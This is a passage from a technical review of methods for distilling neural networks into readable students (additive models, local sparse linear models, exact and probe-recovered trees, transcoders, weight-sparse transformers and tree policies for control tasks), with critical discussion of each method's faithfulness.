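A test on pneumonia patients gives stronger evidence that the curves follow the teacher. Tan and colleagues trained a network on measurements that doctors had sorted into ranges, such as bands of blood oxygen and breathing rate. They gave the student the original measurements and the network's outputs, but not the ranges. The student's curves recovered the expected ranges, and they differed from the curves of a student whose teacher was trained on the original measurements.

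The method also found a suspicious pattern in a network trained on FICO credit data. For 16 features, the prediction should move in a known direction as the feature rises, and 15 of them behaved as expected. The exception was the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account. The prediction should have fallen as this number rose, but the student's curve climbed. Tan and colleagues checked the network by varying this feature across its range for every applicant while holding the others fixed. The prediction rose for 70% of applicants. The student had therefore revealed a real fault, but its single curve did not show that the other 30% were exceptions.

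They also distilled a network at several stages of its training on medical data. Overconfidence, with logits growing too far from zero, turned out to be a larger part of the overfitting problem than the bumpier curves they had expected.

### Fewer features and fewer interactions

An additive student is easy to read when it has few curves and few interaction terms. In the bicycle example, a student with all 12 features predicted rentals with an error of 0.98. For a study of how well people use such explanations, Tan and colleagues made versions with five and two features, which had errors of 1.07 and 1.14. Dropping ten of the twelve curves raised the error only slightly. A linear student with two features had an error of 1.54, because a straight line can't show the morning and evening peaks.

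Leaving out interactions reduced accuracy much more. The next table compares the network's accuracy with that of several students. The first two columns give errors (lower is better), and the others give AUC as a percentage (higher is better).

| Model | Bicycle rentals | Loan scores | MAGIC | Pneumonia | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.1 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Additive student | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
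| Additive student with pairs | 0.60 | 2.13 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Sparse linear student | 1.39 | 3.45 | 86.9 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Decision tree student | 0.60 | 2.66 | 91.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 |

Pairs matter most on the bicycle data because weekend demand peaks between 10 and 4 instead of at commuting times. A student without pairs must use the same hourly curve for weekdays and weekends. On the pneumonia and credit data, even a linear student is almost as accurate as the network, so pairs can't help much. The tree matches the additive student with pairs on the bicycle data only if it is very large. A tree with 64 leaves had an error of 1.00.

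With 12 features there are 66 possible pairs, and with 22 there are 231. Each pair adds a surface to read, so designers want to keep only the pairs that matter. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026) uses real outcomes to choose which pairs to keep. It starts from a network that predicts death within a year of a heart transplant from 22 features. It extracts a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair by averaging the network's log-odds over the other features. It then fits a linear model to the actual deaths, with these 253 terms as inputs and an L1 penalty to remove most of them.

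The resulting model had 20 curves and 10 surfaces, and a doctor can use it as a nomogram, a chart for looking up points and adding them. On patients from later years, it kept more than 90% of the network's advantage over guessing. A stronger penalty left 10 curves and no surfaces, and this version failed the same test. After Pigot and colleagues refitted the 10 curves to the outcomes, the nomogram seemed to pass, but the margin of error was too wide to be sure.

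Unlike ordinary distillation, this procedure takes the shapes from the network but uses the deaths to select which ones to keep. A missing term didn't help to predict deaths, but the network may still use it. The network may not have been necessary, since two kinds of additive model trained directly on the outcomes reached AUCs of 0.645 and 0.647, while the network and the other models converted had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.65.

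Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, take only the choice of interactions from the teacher. Their teacher is TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. Its developers trained it in advance on many synthetic tables, and it makes predictions for a new table after reading labelled rows from it. The method, TabDistill, works as follows:

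1. For each row, it hides different combinations of features and records how TabPFN's output changes.
2. From these changes, it estimates which groups of two or three features have a joint effect beyond their separate ones.
3. It counts how often each group appears across all the rows and keeps the most frequent.
4. It trains an additive model on the true labels, with those groups as its interaction terms.

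Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 79 small datasets against FAST, the standard way of choosing pairs, and RuleFit, which takes interactions from a forest of trees. They ranked nine methods by accuracy on each dataset, including seven variants of their own. With one interaction allowed, TabDistill's average rank on regression tasks was 1.8, compared with 3.6 for FAST and 6.7 for RuleFit. With eight allowed, the ranks were 4.2, 4.9 and 4.7. A good choice of interactions matters most when the model can include only a few, which is also when it is easiest to read. Ranks don't show how large the improvements were. By AUC, FAST did slightly better than TabDistill with five or six interactions.

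Unlike FAST, TabDistill can find interactions among three features. In a dataset of used Fiat 500 cars, it found one between longitude, latitude and model type, because location affects the prices of sport models differently from those of other models. The additive model learns the shape of each interaction from the data, so a reader learns more from it about car prices than about TabPFN. Jia and colleagues warn that any spurious interaction in the foundation model can pass into the additive model.

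### A separate linear student for each case

A sparse linear model is the easiest of these students to read, but it was the least accurate on three of the five datasets in the table above. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, get round this by fitting a new sparse linear model for every case they want to predict. The teacher has two roles. It determines which training examples count most, giving more weight to those whose predicted outcomes are close to the new case's. It also supplies one artificial example, which is the new case labelled with the teacher's own prediction. The student's coefficients $\beta$ minimise

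$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j S_j\,(y_j - x_j\cdot\beta)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}\big(\phi(x^*) - x^*\cdot\beta\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_k |\beta_k|$$

The first term fits the true outcomes $y_j$, with weights $S_j$ that add up to 1. The second pulls the student towards the teacher's prediction $\phi(x^*)$ for the new case $x^*$, and the third is an L1 penalty. The effective number of training examples, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is $1/\sum_j S_j^2$, the same formula that Yang uses to count a node's features. The factor $\mu$ is the error of a single linear model for all cases divided by the teacher's error. If $\mu$ is 1 or less, the teacher is no better than the linear model, so the method uses the linear model.

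Craig and colleagues illustrate this by predicting the fuel economy of cars in miles per gallon, with TabPFN as the teacher. Here $\mu$ was 2.03 and the effective number of examples was typically 141 out of 235, which gave the artificial example a weight of about 0.17, roughly 40 times the average weight of a training car. On 157 test cars, the average squared error was 5.59 for the local students, 5.25 for the teacher and 10.81 for the global lasso, a single linear model with an L1 penalty. The number of cylinders helped to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient, while its coefficient in the global model was zero. Across 17 datasets, the local students typically recovered 94% of the teacher's advantage over the global model.

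This accuracy is weak evidence that the coefficients are right. Each student makes only one prediction, which the artificial example pulls towards the teacher's, and many different sets of coefficients could produce that same prediction. The coefficients are also unusual in that they describe how features relate to fuel economy among cars with similar predicted economy, which may be quite different in other ways. If all the neighbours had the same prediction and the teacher was right on average, no feature would help predict their outcomes, and every coefficient would shrink to zero. The method avoids this only because its neighbourhoods are wide enough to include cars with different predictions.

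A reader who wants to know how the network responds near one input needs a different kind of local student, such as LIME. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) builds such students from splines instead of linear models, and reports that they approximate the network with 32% lower error on average than existing local methods. Craig and colleagues reject such after-the-fact explanations and have the readable student make the prediction itself, but their system still needs the teacher for every new case, and nobody can see why the teacher rates two cases as similar.

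To check which coefficients to trust, Craig and colleagues add a little random noise to the fitting problem, refit the student 100 times and count how often each feature keeps a non-zero weight. The student for one car used seven features, five of which kept a non-zero weight in more than 90% of the refits. The check matters much more when there are many features. In data from breast cancer patients, they predicted the activity of the gene BRCA1 from that of 17,322 other genes. The global model used 123 genes and the typical local student used 94, but only about 15 of those 94 kept a non-zero weight in more than 90% of the refits.

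## Students that use the network's internal layers

A student can match a network's outputs without following the network's steps. If a network approves loans only for applicants with high income and low debts, a tree that tests income first and a tree that tests debts first can both match it perfectly. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) suggests that comparing intermediate steps could narrow the choice, since two sorting programs that had to match in memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. For a network, the equivalent of checking the memory is using its weights or the activations of its hidden units.

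### Converting a network exactly

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network is the same linear function for all inputs that switch on the same set of units. A tree whose tests identify that set can therefore reproduce the network exactly.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, use this to convert networks that choose actions in simple control tasks. Their smallest example has two inputs, $x_0$ and $x_1$, one hidden unit and three possible actions. The hidden unit outputs $z = \max(x_1, 0)$, the scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and $z$, and the network takes the action with the highest score. The algorithm builds the tree from the root down:

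1. It looks for a hidden unit that is on for some inputs reaching the node and off for others, and splits on that unit. The root therefore tests whether $x_1 > 0$.
2. If no such unit remains but more than one action could still win, it splits on which of two actions has the higher score. On the right branch, this test is whether $x_1 > 0.001$.
3. If only one action can win, it makes a leaf.

The finished tree has three leaves, which choose action 1 when $x_1$ is at most 0, action 1 again when $x_1$ is between 0 and 0.001, and action 3 when $x_1$ is above 0.001. The algorithm uses linear programs to avoid building branches that no input could take. Chang and colleagues call the tree a soft decision tree because each node has a sigmoid. However, an input goes right whenever the sigmoid is above 0.5, so the tree behaves like a hard one with oblique splits. The conversion needs no training data,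 and they prove that the tree and the network choose the same action for every possible input.

The test at 0 never affects the action, so it would be unnecessary in a tree trained on the network's outputs. It appears here because the hidden unit switches on at 0. Each path therefore shows which of the original network's hidden units are on and which are off. The order of the tests does not come from the network, which computes all the units in a layer together.

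Exact trees can be very large. For $n$ inputs, $K$ actions and hidden layers with $N_l$ units each, Chang and colleagues show that the number of leaves is at most

$$2^{K-1}\prod_{l}\;\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{N_l}{k}$$

With two inputs, three actions and two hidden layers of 32 units, this limit is about 1.1 million. Doubling the width of both layers multiplies it by about 15. The limit is polynomial in the width for a fixed number of inputs and layers, but it grows very quickly with the number of inputs. For 784-pixel images, the same two hidden layers give a limit above $2^{64}$. Actual trees can be much smaller. Chang and colleagues converted each of their controllers, which had two or four inputs, in under a minute.

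Chang and colleagues wanted the trees for verification, which means proving that a controller will succeed from every starting point in a given range. One task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill. With the network from the example, proofs took over 60,000 seconds when they covered more than 38 time steps. With the three-leaf tree, they took that long only beyond 64 steps. Trees also sped up a second method, which works out the reachable positions a step or two at a time, by up to 21 times for the car and up to two times for balancing a pole on a cart. A proof about the tree also holds for the network, so the network can stay in control of the car. They did not test whether people could read the trees.

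### Searching the activations for a tree

Some networks may have learned a function that a small decision tree could compute, even though their structure doesn't resemble one. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks when an algorithm can recover that tree efficiently. In this theory, each test in the tree checks one feature, which is either 0 or 1. Recovering the tree from the network's outputs alone is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm that always works. Using the network's activations makes the problem easier if they satisfy a condition called the linear representation hypothesis.

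Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of all the hidden units' activations for input $x$. For a set of tests $S$, such as "feature 3 is 1 and feature 7 is 0", let $\text{AND}_S(x)$ be 1 if the input passes them all and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that for every path starting at the root, including paths that stop partway down, there are weights $w_S$ with

$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \text{AND}_S(x) \;\text{ for all } x, \qquad \lVert w_S \rVert \le \tau$$

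In other words, a weighted sum of the activations shows whether the input follows that path, and the weights are no larger than some limit $\tau$. The algorithm has two phases:

1. **Search.** It starts with the empty path and tries every way of adding one test. For each candidate, it trains a linear probe, which is a linear model that predicts from the activations whether an input passes all the tests. It keeps the candidates whose probes succeed, extends each by another test, and repeats.
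2. **Stitching.** For each path it has found, it estimates how often the network outputs 1 and how often 0 when an input follows that path. It then assembles the paths into the tree that agrees with the network most often.

Trying every path of up to five tests on 100 features would take about 2.5 billion probes. Boix-Adserà proves that if the activations and weights are limited in size, the activations can encode only a limited number of these paths, so the list of candidates stays short. When all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the number of hidden units, the size of the tree and the limits on the weights and activations. For other data, the time can also grow exponentially with the tree's depth. This matters for a deep, narrow tree but matters little for a balanced one, whose size also grows exponentially with depth.

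To test the algorithm, Boix-Adserà generated five random trees at each depth from 2 to 5, trained a network on examples labelled by each tree, and tried to recover the trees from the networks. The version tested kept a fixed number of the best candidates at each stage. At depth 3, keeping 50 candidates recovered all five trees perfectly, using 1.4% of the possible probes. At depth 5, keeping 10 candidates gave trees that were right on 69% to 81% of inputs. Keeping 1,000 raised this to between 97% and 100%, using about 0.02% of the possible probes.

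These networks had learned from trees, so the experiment doesn't show how often the assumption holds for networks trained on photographs or medical records. A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain information, which later layers may not use. In the loan example, the activations might encode both "high income" and "low debts". The search would then find the paths for both trees, and the stitching phase, which compares only outputs, would provide no basis for choosing between them.

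### Coarse decisions before fine ones

A network's layers run in a known order, so researchers can test what each one can distinguish. *Tree-like Decision Distillation* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined a 56-layer image network trained on small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. After the first third of the layers, the network's features separated animals from vehicles with 80.1% accuracy but the ten classes with only 34.0%. After the second third, they separated four broader groups with 73.0% accuracy and the ten classes with 50.2%.

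Separating two groups is easier than separating ten, and always answering "animal" would be right 60% of the time. Song and colleagues therefore estimated how well layer 37 would separate animals from vehicles if its mistakes among the ten classes were random. The estimate was about 77%, while the actual figures were 86.7% for one group and 90.8% for the other.

Their method transfers this order of decisions to a smaller network. For each chosen layer of the teacher, they average the features of each class, cluster the classes into a tree by similarity, and merge branches that the layer cannot separate well. Each remaining leaf is a group of classes that the layer separates well from the others. They attach a small classifier to the matching layer of the student, train it to sort images into the same groups, and remove it after training. On a dataset with 100 classes, the teacher reached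 72.3% accuracy. A 20-layer student reached 69.1% when trained alone, 70.7% with ordinary distillation, and 71.5% with this method.

The student is itself a neural network, no easier to read than others of its size. The readable part is the tree of classes at each layer, which describes the teacher. Like Boix-Adserà's probes, the tree shows what someone could work out from a layer's features, but the layer may not be making that decision. Part of the order may simply reflect which pictures look alike. In a network for the 100-class dataset, Song and colleagues checked whether the five classes nearest to each class included one from the same human-defined category. This was true for 45% of classes at the first layer and 84% at layer 37, compared with 19% for random choices. The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for the coarse-to-fine account, because a student whose middle layers learned softened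 versions of the teacher's final predictions also did well.

### Trees for single neurons

A student can also describe one hidden unit, or neuron, at a time. OthelloGPT is a transformer (the type of network used for language models) trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a tree of depth 4 to each neuron in OthelloGPT's feed-forward layers, which process each position in a sequence separately. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the contents of each square, the last move and the pieces it flipped. In layer 5, the trees had an $R^2$ above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Sparse linear models did worse, probably because many neurons respond to combinations, such as a diagonal line of pieces that makes a particular move legal.

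Singh and colleagues then tested the trees inside the original network. When they replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing the same neurons with their average activations made its predictions much worse. In a more specific test, they picked two patterns that could each make a move to a certain square legal and switched off the neurons whose trees responded to the first. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where the first pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where the second did.

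The tenfold difference is good evidence that the trees describe what these neurons do in OthelloGPT. But in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also detect the pattern. The trees take the board state as input, which the network has to compute from a list of moves. They therefore describe what a neuron responds to but not how the earlier layers compute it. Those layers contain fewer neurons that a small tree can describe.

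### Transcoders

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so describing them one by one may not help. A transcoder replaces a whole feed-forward layer with a larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. In its basic form, it predicts the layer's output from its input $x$:

$$\hat{y}(x) = c + \sum_i d_i \,\text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The weights $e_i$ determine what feature $i$ detects, $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the output when active, and $c$ is a constant. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations but not how the layer computes them.

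A transcoder has to match the network at every layer it replaces, so it has less room to use a different method than a student that matches only the final output. Olah shows with a small example that it can still do so. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution, using one feature for positive values and one for negative values of each input. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0. This time the transcoder learned a feature that recognised this point and produced all three outputs at once. The original layer has no such feature, but the transcoder learned it because the penalty on active features is lower for one active feature than for three.

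The two mechanisms give the same output at the repeated point, but their outputs change differently when the input changes slightly. In the original layer, changing the first input changes only the first output, whereas with the memorised feature, it changes all three. The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input, captures this difference. When Olah also penalised differences between the two Jacobians, the memorised feature disappeared. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

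Transcoders that write to several later layers at once have even more freedom to depart from the model's real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical model whose true steps the researchers knew. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same behaviour. Someone studying the transcoders would wrongly conclude that the model reaches its answer directly, without intermediate results.

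Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for the same problem in 13 published transcoders for real language models. They found that some features closely match a single neuron, in both what they detect and what they add to the output. In late layers, these features were a minority but accounted for about half or more of all feature activations in most of the models. The remaining features did not match the layer's Jacobian and varied more between training runs, and a feature that appears in one run but not the next reflects the transcoder more than the network.

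They also built a replacement for the layer from its original neurons, keeping only the most active ones for each input and adding a small trained correction. It reproduced the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but kept the language model's final predictions closer to the original. Transcoders were much better at picking out specific concepts. For 75.6% of a set of common two-word phrases, the researchers found a transcoder feature that responded to the phrase, but they found almost no such neurons. These features may be useful for finding where a phrase occurs even if the layer doesn't use anything like them in its computation.

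### Weight-sparse transformers and bridges

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, make a whole transformer sparse. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they keep. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which are easier to trace, just as sparsity gives a soft tree short tests.

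They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest neurons and other internal units that could do the task with all the others frozen at their average activations. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model with similar overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later attention step copies that record to the end of the string.

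The 16-fold figure compares two models that Gao and colleagues trained separately. It shows that a transformer can do these tasks with small circuits, but not that the dense model contains the same circuits in a tangled form. A sparse model's circuit for counting nested brackets takes an average over the preceding text, which suggested that a long list would dilute the count and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability, which hints that the two kinds of model share some methods.

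Small circuits can also give a wrong picture of the sparse model itself. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits, then applied the search to a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she", so the search can apparently build a circuit for something the model never learned to do. In circuits for real tasks, some units also played a different role than they did in the full model. Drori set the unused units to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori attributes the problems to the search method rather than to sparse training.

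*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights in these models rather than circuits. It reports that an automated method could describe the role of up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights that matter most to the predictions, compared with 0–3% in dense models. This finding, too, is about the sparse models.

Gao and colleagues train a sparse student model to agree with an existing dense model at many points in the computation. The dense model stays fixed, and bridges connect the two. Before each attention and feed-forward step, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates the sparse model's activations back. Both are linear maps, except that the first also keeps only the largest values. Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs hybrids, in which one model does the first part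 of the computation and the other finishes it, and rewards the sparse model when the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's.

Gao and colleagues report two tests of bridges, both on a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and found the unit in the sparse model that records the type of mark. They set its activation to the value it would have for a single mark and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a unit that distinguishes "while True", which needs a colon, from "return True", which needs a new line. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

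These tests show that the dense model has directions in its activations that affect the predicted behaviour, but not that it computes the type of quotation mark in the same steps as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and don't report how much of the dense model's computation the bridged circuits account for. Drori's code can train bridges, but the article gives no results for them.

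Work on a related method suggests that a student's steps may differ considerably from the original network's. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training a trained model so that its attention uses fewer connections. In GPT-2, an early language model, the circuits before and after this training overlapped by only about 40–50%. The researchers expected this because they wanted a simpler model and weren't trying to preserve the original circuits. But even a sparse model that starts from the dense model's weights can do much of its computation differently.

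Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to explain a leading language model completely with bridges. They suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important set of tasks instead, such as those involving deception or refusals.

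## Trees distilled from control policies

Chang and colleagues could convert controllers into exactly equivalent trees because their networks were small. For larger networks, researchers usually fit a tree to the network's recorded behaviour. A controller follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, or state. Networks usually learn policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

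To distil a policy, researchers run the network on its task many times, record each state together with the action the network chose, and train a tree to predict the action from the state. Each record is an ordinary labelled example, so the usual methods for training hard and soft trees apply. The difficulty comes when the tree takes control, because its mistakes then affect its later inputs, which doesn't happen when classifying digits. If the tree steers a car the wrong way, for example, the next view of the road changes.

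### Why small errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how a small error rate can become a large one when a student is trained only on states its teacher visits. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and the student makes a mistake in a fraction $\epsilon$ of those states. If mistakes didn't affect later states, the student would make about $T\epsilon$ of them. But the first mistake can lead to a state that is missing from the training data, where the student may go wrong again, and so on until the task ends. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows as $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 200 steps, $T\epsilon$ is 0.2 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 40.

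They saw this in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the teacher was a planning program and the students were linear classifiers. The students often got stuck against obstacles. The teacher always jumped from some distance away, so its games contained no examples of Mario standing right next to an obstacle. Recording more of the teacher's games didn't help, because they contained the same well-timed jumps.

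### Labelling the student's own states

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects training data from the states that the student reaches:

1. Record the teacher performing the task, and train a first student on the recording.
2. Let the student perform the task, and label every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new student.
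4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the student that performs best in validation.

In a racing game with a human teacher, students trained only on the human's laps kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps they trained on. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. A network is a convenient teacher for DAgger because it can label any input, as in TREPAN.

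Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss from imitation then grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over afterwards. $u$ is small if the teacher can recover quickly from any mistake, but it may be as large as $T$ if one mistake can end the task, in which case the guarantee is no better than before.

### Weighting the costliest mistakes

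Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with such states by giving them more weight. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses the teacher's estimates of $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the teacher from then on. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total future reward if the teacher chooses the action. For example, when a controller is balancing an upright pole on a cart, pushing left might be worth 100 and pushing right 99, so the state has a weight of 1. If the pole is about to fall, the right push might be worth 95 and the wrong one 3, which gives a weight of 92. VIPER collects data as DAgger does, but before fitting each tree it resamples the data in proportion to these weights. CART then sees the second state about 92 times as often as the first.

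An artificial example in the paper shows why matching as many of the teacher's actions as possible can be a poor goal. A controller starts in the middle of a corridor, with a reward of 99 down a side passage one step before the left end and a reward of 98.5 at the right end. The teacher goes left and turns into the passage. A student that always goes left differs from the teacher in only one state but receives no reward, while one that always goes right receives 98.5 despite differing from the teacher in almost every state.

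On the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees that reached a given score, where 21 is perfect:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are still larger than they need to be for their performance. In VIPER's Pong experiment, the teacher network worked from screen images, while the tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle. The tree can therefore describe when the network moves the paddle, but not which parts of the screen the network uses to decide.

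Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees whose behaviour they could verify. For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a tree with only 31 nodes that scored perfectly. A program for checking logical formulas then found a case in which the tree could lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one test at the top of the tree, and proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. The original network did not fail in that case, so a person using the first tree to look for faults in the network would have reported one that the network did not have.

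VIPER's weights are well suited to a tree that will replace the network, but less so to one that should describe it. In states where the choice of action hardly affects the reward, the tree can differ from the network at almost no cost. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, raise another objection. DAgger and VIPER add states that the teacher might never encounter, and these can change the tree's structure. They propose using only the teacher's recorded states and choosing the tree $\mathbb{T}$ that minimises

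$$\sum_{s}\Big(-A(s,\mathbb{T}(s)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\mathbb{T}(s)\neq\pi^*(s)]\Big)$$

Here $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better or worse an action is than the teacher's usual behaviour, and $\pi^*(s)$ is the teacher's action. The first term gives each wrong action its own penalty, whereas VIPER weights a state by its worst action. The second term adds a fixed penalty $\alpha$ whenever the tree's action differs from the teacher's. Small trees need this penalty because a tree that optimises only the first term may drift away from the recorded states.

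### Soft trees for games and simple control tasks

In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees*, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a network that played a research version of *Super Mario Bros.* into a soft decision tree. They examined the filters at the tree's nodes to find which features of the game led to which action probabilities. Nowé, one of the researchers, describes the filters in lecture slides as showing the important regions of the game state. Regions that are important to the tree's decisions may not be important to the network's, however. The researchers call their work a preliminary step towards interpreting the network's behaviour.

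In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) compared soft and hard trees on three standard tasks, using plain imitation without DAgger. The first task was MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to reach a hilltop within 200 steps. The controller observes the car's position and velocity and can push left, push right or do nothing. They recorded the network over 1,500 attempts and trained trees of depths 2 to 9 on 167,085 examples, split equally among the three actions.

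The second task was CartPole, balancing a pole on a cart for 200 steps. The table gives the number of parameters in each network and in the smallest tree of each kind that performed about as well:

| Task | Network | Soft tree | Hard tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1,419 | 190 | 330 |
| CartPole | 38,531 | 52 | 6 |

The MountainCar soft tree had a depth of 5 and about 13% as many parameters as the network. Its average reward was slightly lower, but the margins of error overlapped. Hard trees matched or slightly beat the network from depth 7 upwards. It is unclear what the 330 parameters reported for the depth-7 tree include. Dahlin and colleagues say they counted two for each test, which would mean 165 tests, but a tree of that depth can have at most 127. They may have counted the leaves as well, which would mean 82 tests. The soft tree had 31 tests, each combining position and velocity.

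In CartPole, the hard tree has six parameters, enough for at most three tests, each with one feature and one threshold. Bastani and colleagues found that a single test was enough in a similar task. The network's 38,531 parameters were therefore far more than the task needed, so success here is weak evidence that small trees can replace networks in harder tasks. These students also avoided the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues describe, perhaps because the tasks are simple and the recordings covered most of the states that matter.

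Dahlin and colleagues measured fidelity as well as reward, by checking how often each tree chose the network's action on an evenly spaced grid of states. In MountainCar, soft trees' fidelity peaked at depth 5, and deeper ones seemed to overfit, while hard trees' fidelity kept rising with depth. In CartPole, soft trees' fidelity had no clear relationship with their rewards. They suggest that the grid included many states that a good controller rarely reaches. A policy's fidelity depends on the states tested, and a grid gives states with a nearly fallen pole as much weight as those with an upright one.

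The third task, CarRacing, was to drive a lap using images of 96 by 96 pixels. The soft trees could not complete the lap. Dahlin and colleagues don't explain why, but each node had 9,216 weights and the recordings contained only 2,310 to 4,068 images. Hard trees of depth 16 or more matched the network on single tracks, and a hard tree of depth 20 matched a network trained on all three tracks. Kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the current image with stored training images, also matched the networks.

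Neither of these students is easy to interpret. Sixteen tests on the brightness of single pixels explain little, and the best three-track kernel machine compared each new image with roughly a thousand stored ones. The test was also made easier by always starting the car from the same point and using tracks the students had seen in training, so they may have done little more than memorise a few laps.

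### Cascading decision trees

Some policies need a large tree because the same calculation appears in many branches. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in a hand-written program for landing a simulated spacecraft. The program first calculates how much to tilt and hover, then uses these two quantities to choose an engine. Written as a single tree, the program repeats the second step under every outcome of the first.

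Their cascading decision tree has two soft trees in sequence. The first tests the raw features, and each of its leaves contains formulas for a few new features, which are weighted sums of the raw ones. The second tree tests the new features, and its leaves hold fixed action probabilities, as in Frosst and Hinton's tree. To make a decision, the model takes the most probable leaf of the first tree, calculates the new features, and takes the most probable leaf of the second. With $R$ raw features, $K$ new ones, $O$ actions and depths $d_1$ and $d_2$, the number of parameters is

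$$(R+1)(2^{d_1}-1) + KR\,2^{d_1} + (K+1)(2^{d_2}-1) + O\,2^{d_2}$$

An ordinary soft tree of depth $d$ has $(R+1)(2^d-1) + O\,2^d$ parameters, where $R$ is the number of raw features and $O$ the number of actions. With eight raw features, four new features, four actions and depths of 2 and 3, the cascading tree has 222 parameters. The paper gives 343 for an ordinary tree of depth 5, but the formula and the paper's results table both give 407. The cascading tree therefore uses about 45% fewer parameters, a larger saving than the 35% the paper reports. The saving comes from the second tree, which tests only a few features and is stored only once.

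On the spacecraft task, a cascading tree with 216 parameters scored 199.5 on average, and an ordinary soft tree with 407 parameters scored 191.3. Scores varied too much for this difference to mean much, but the cascading tree was about half the size. On CartPole, an ordinary soft tree with only 23 parameters already had a perfect score, so a cascading tree was not needed.

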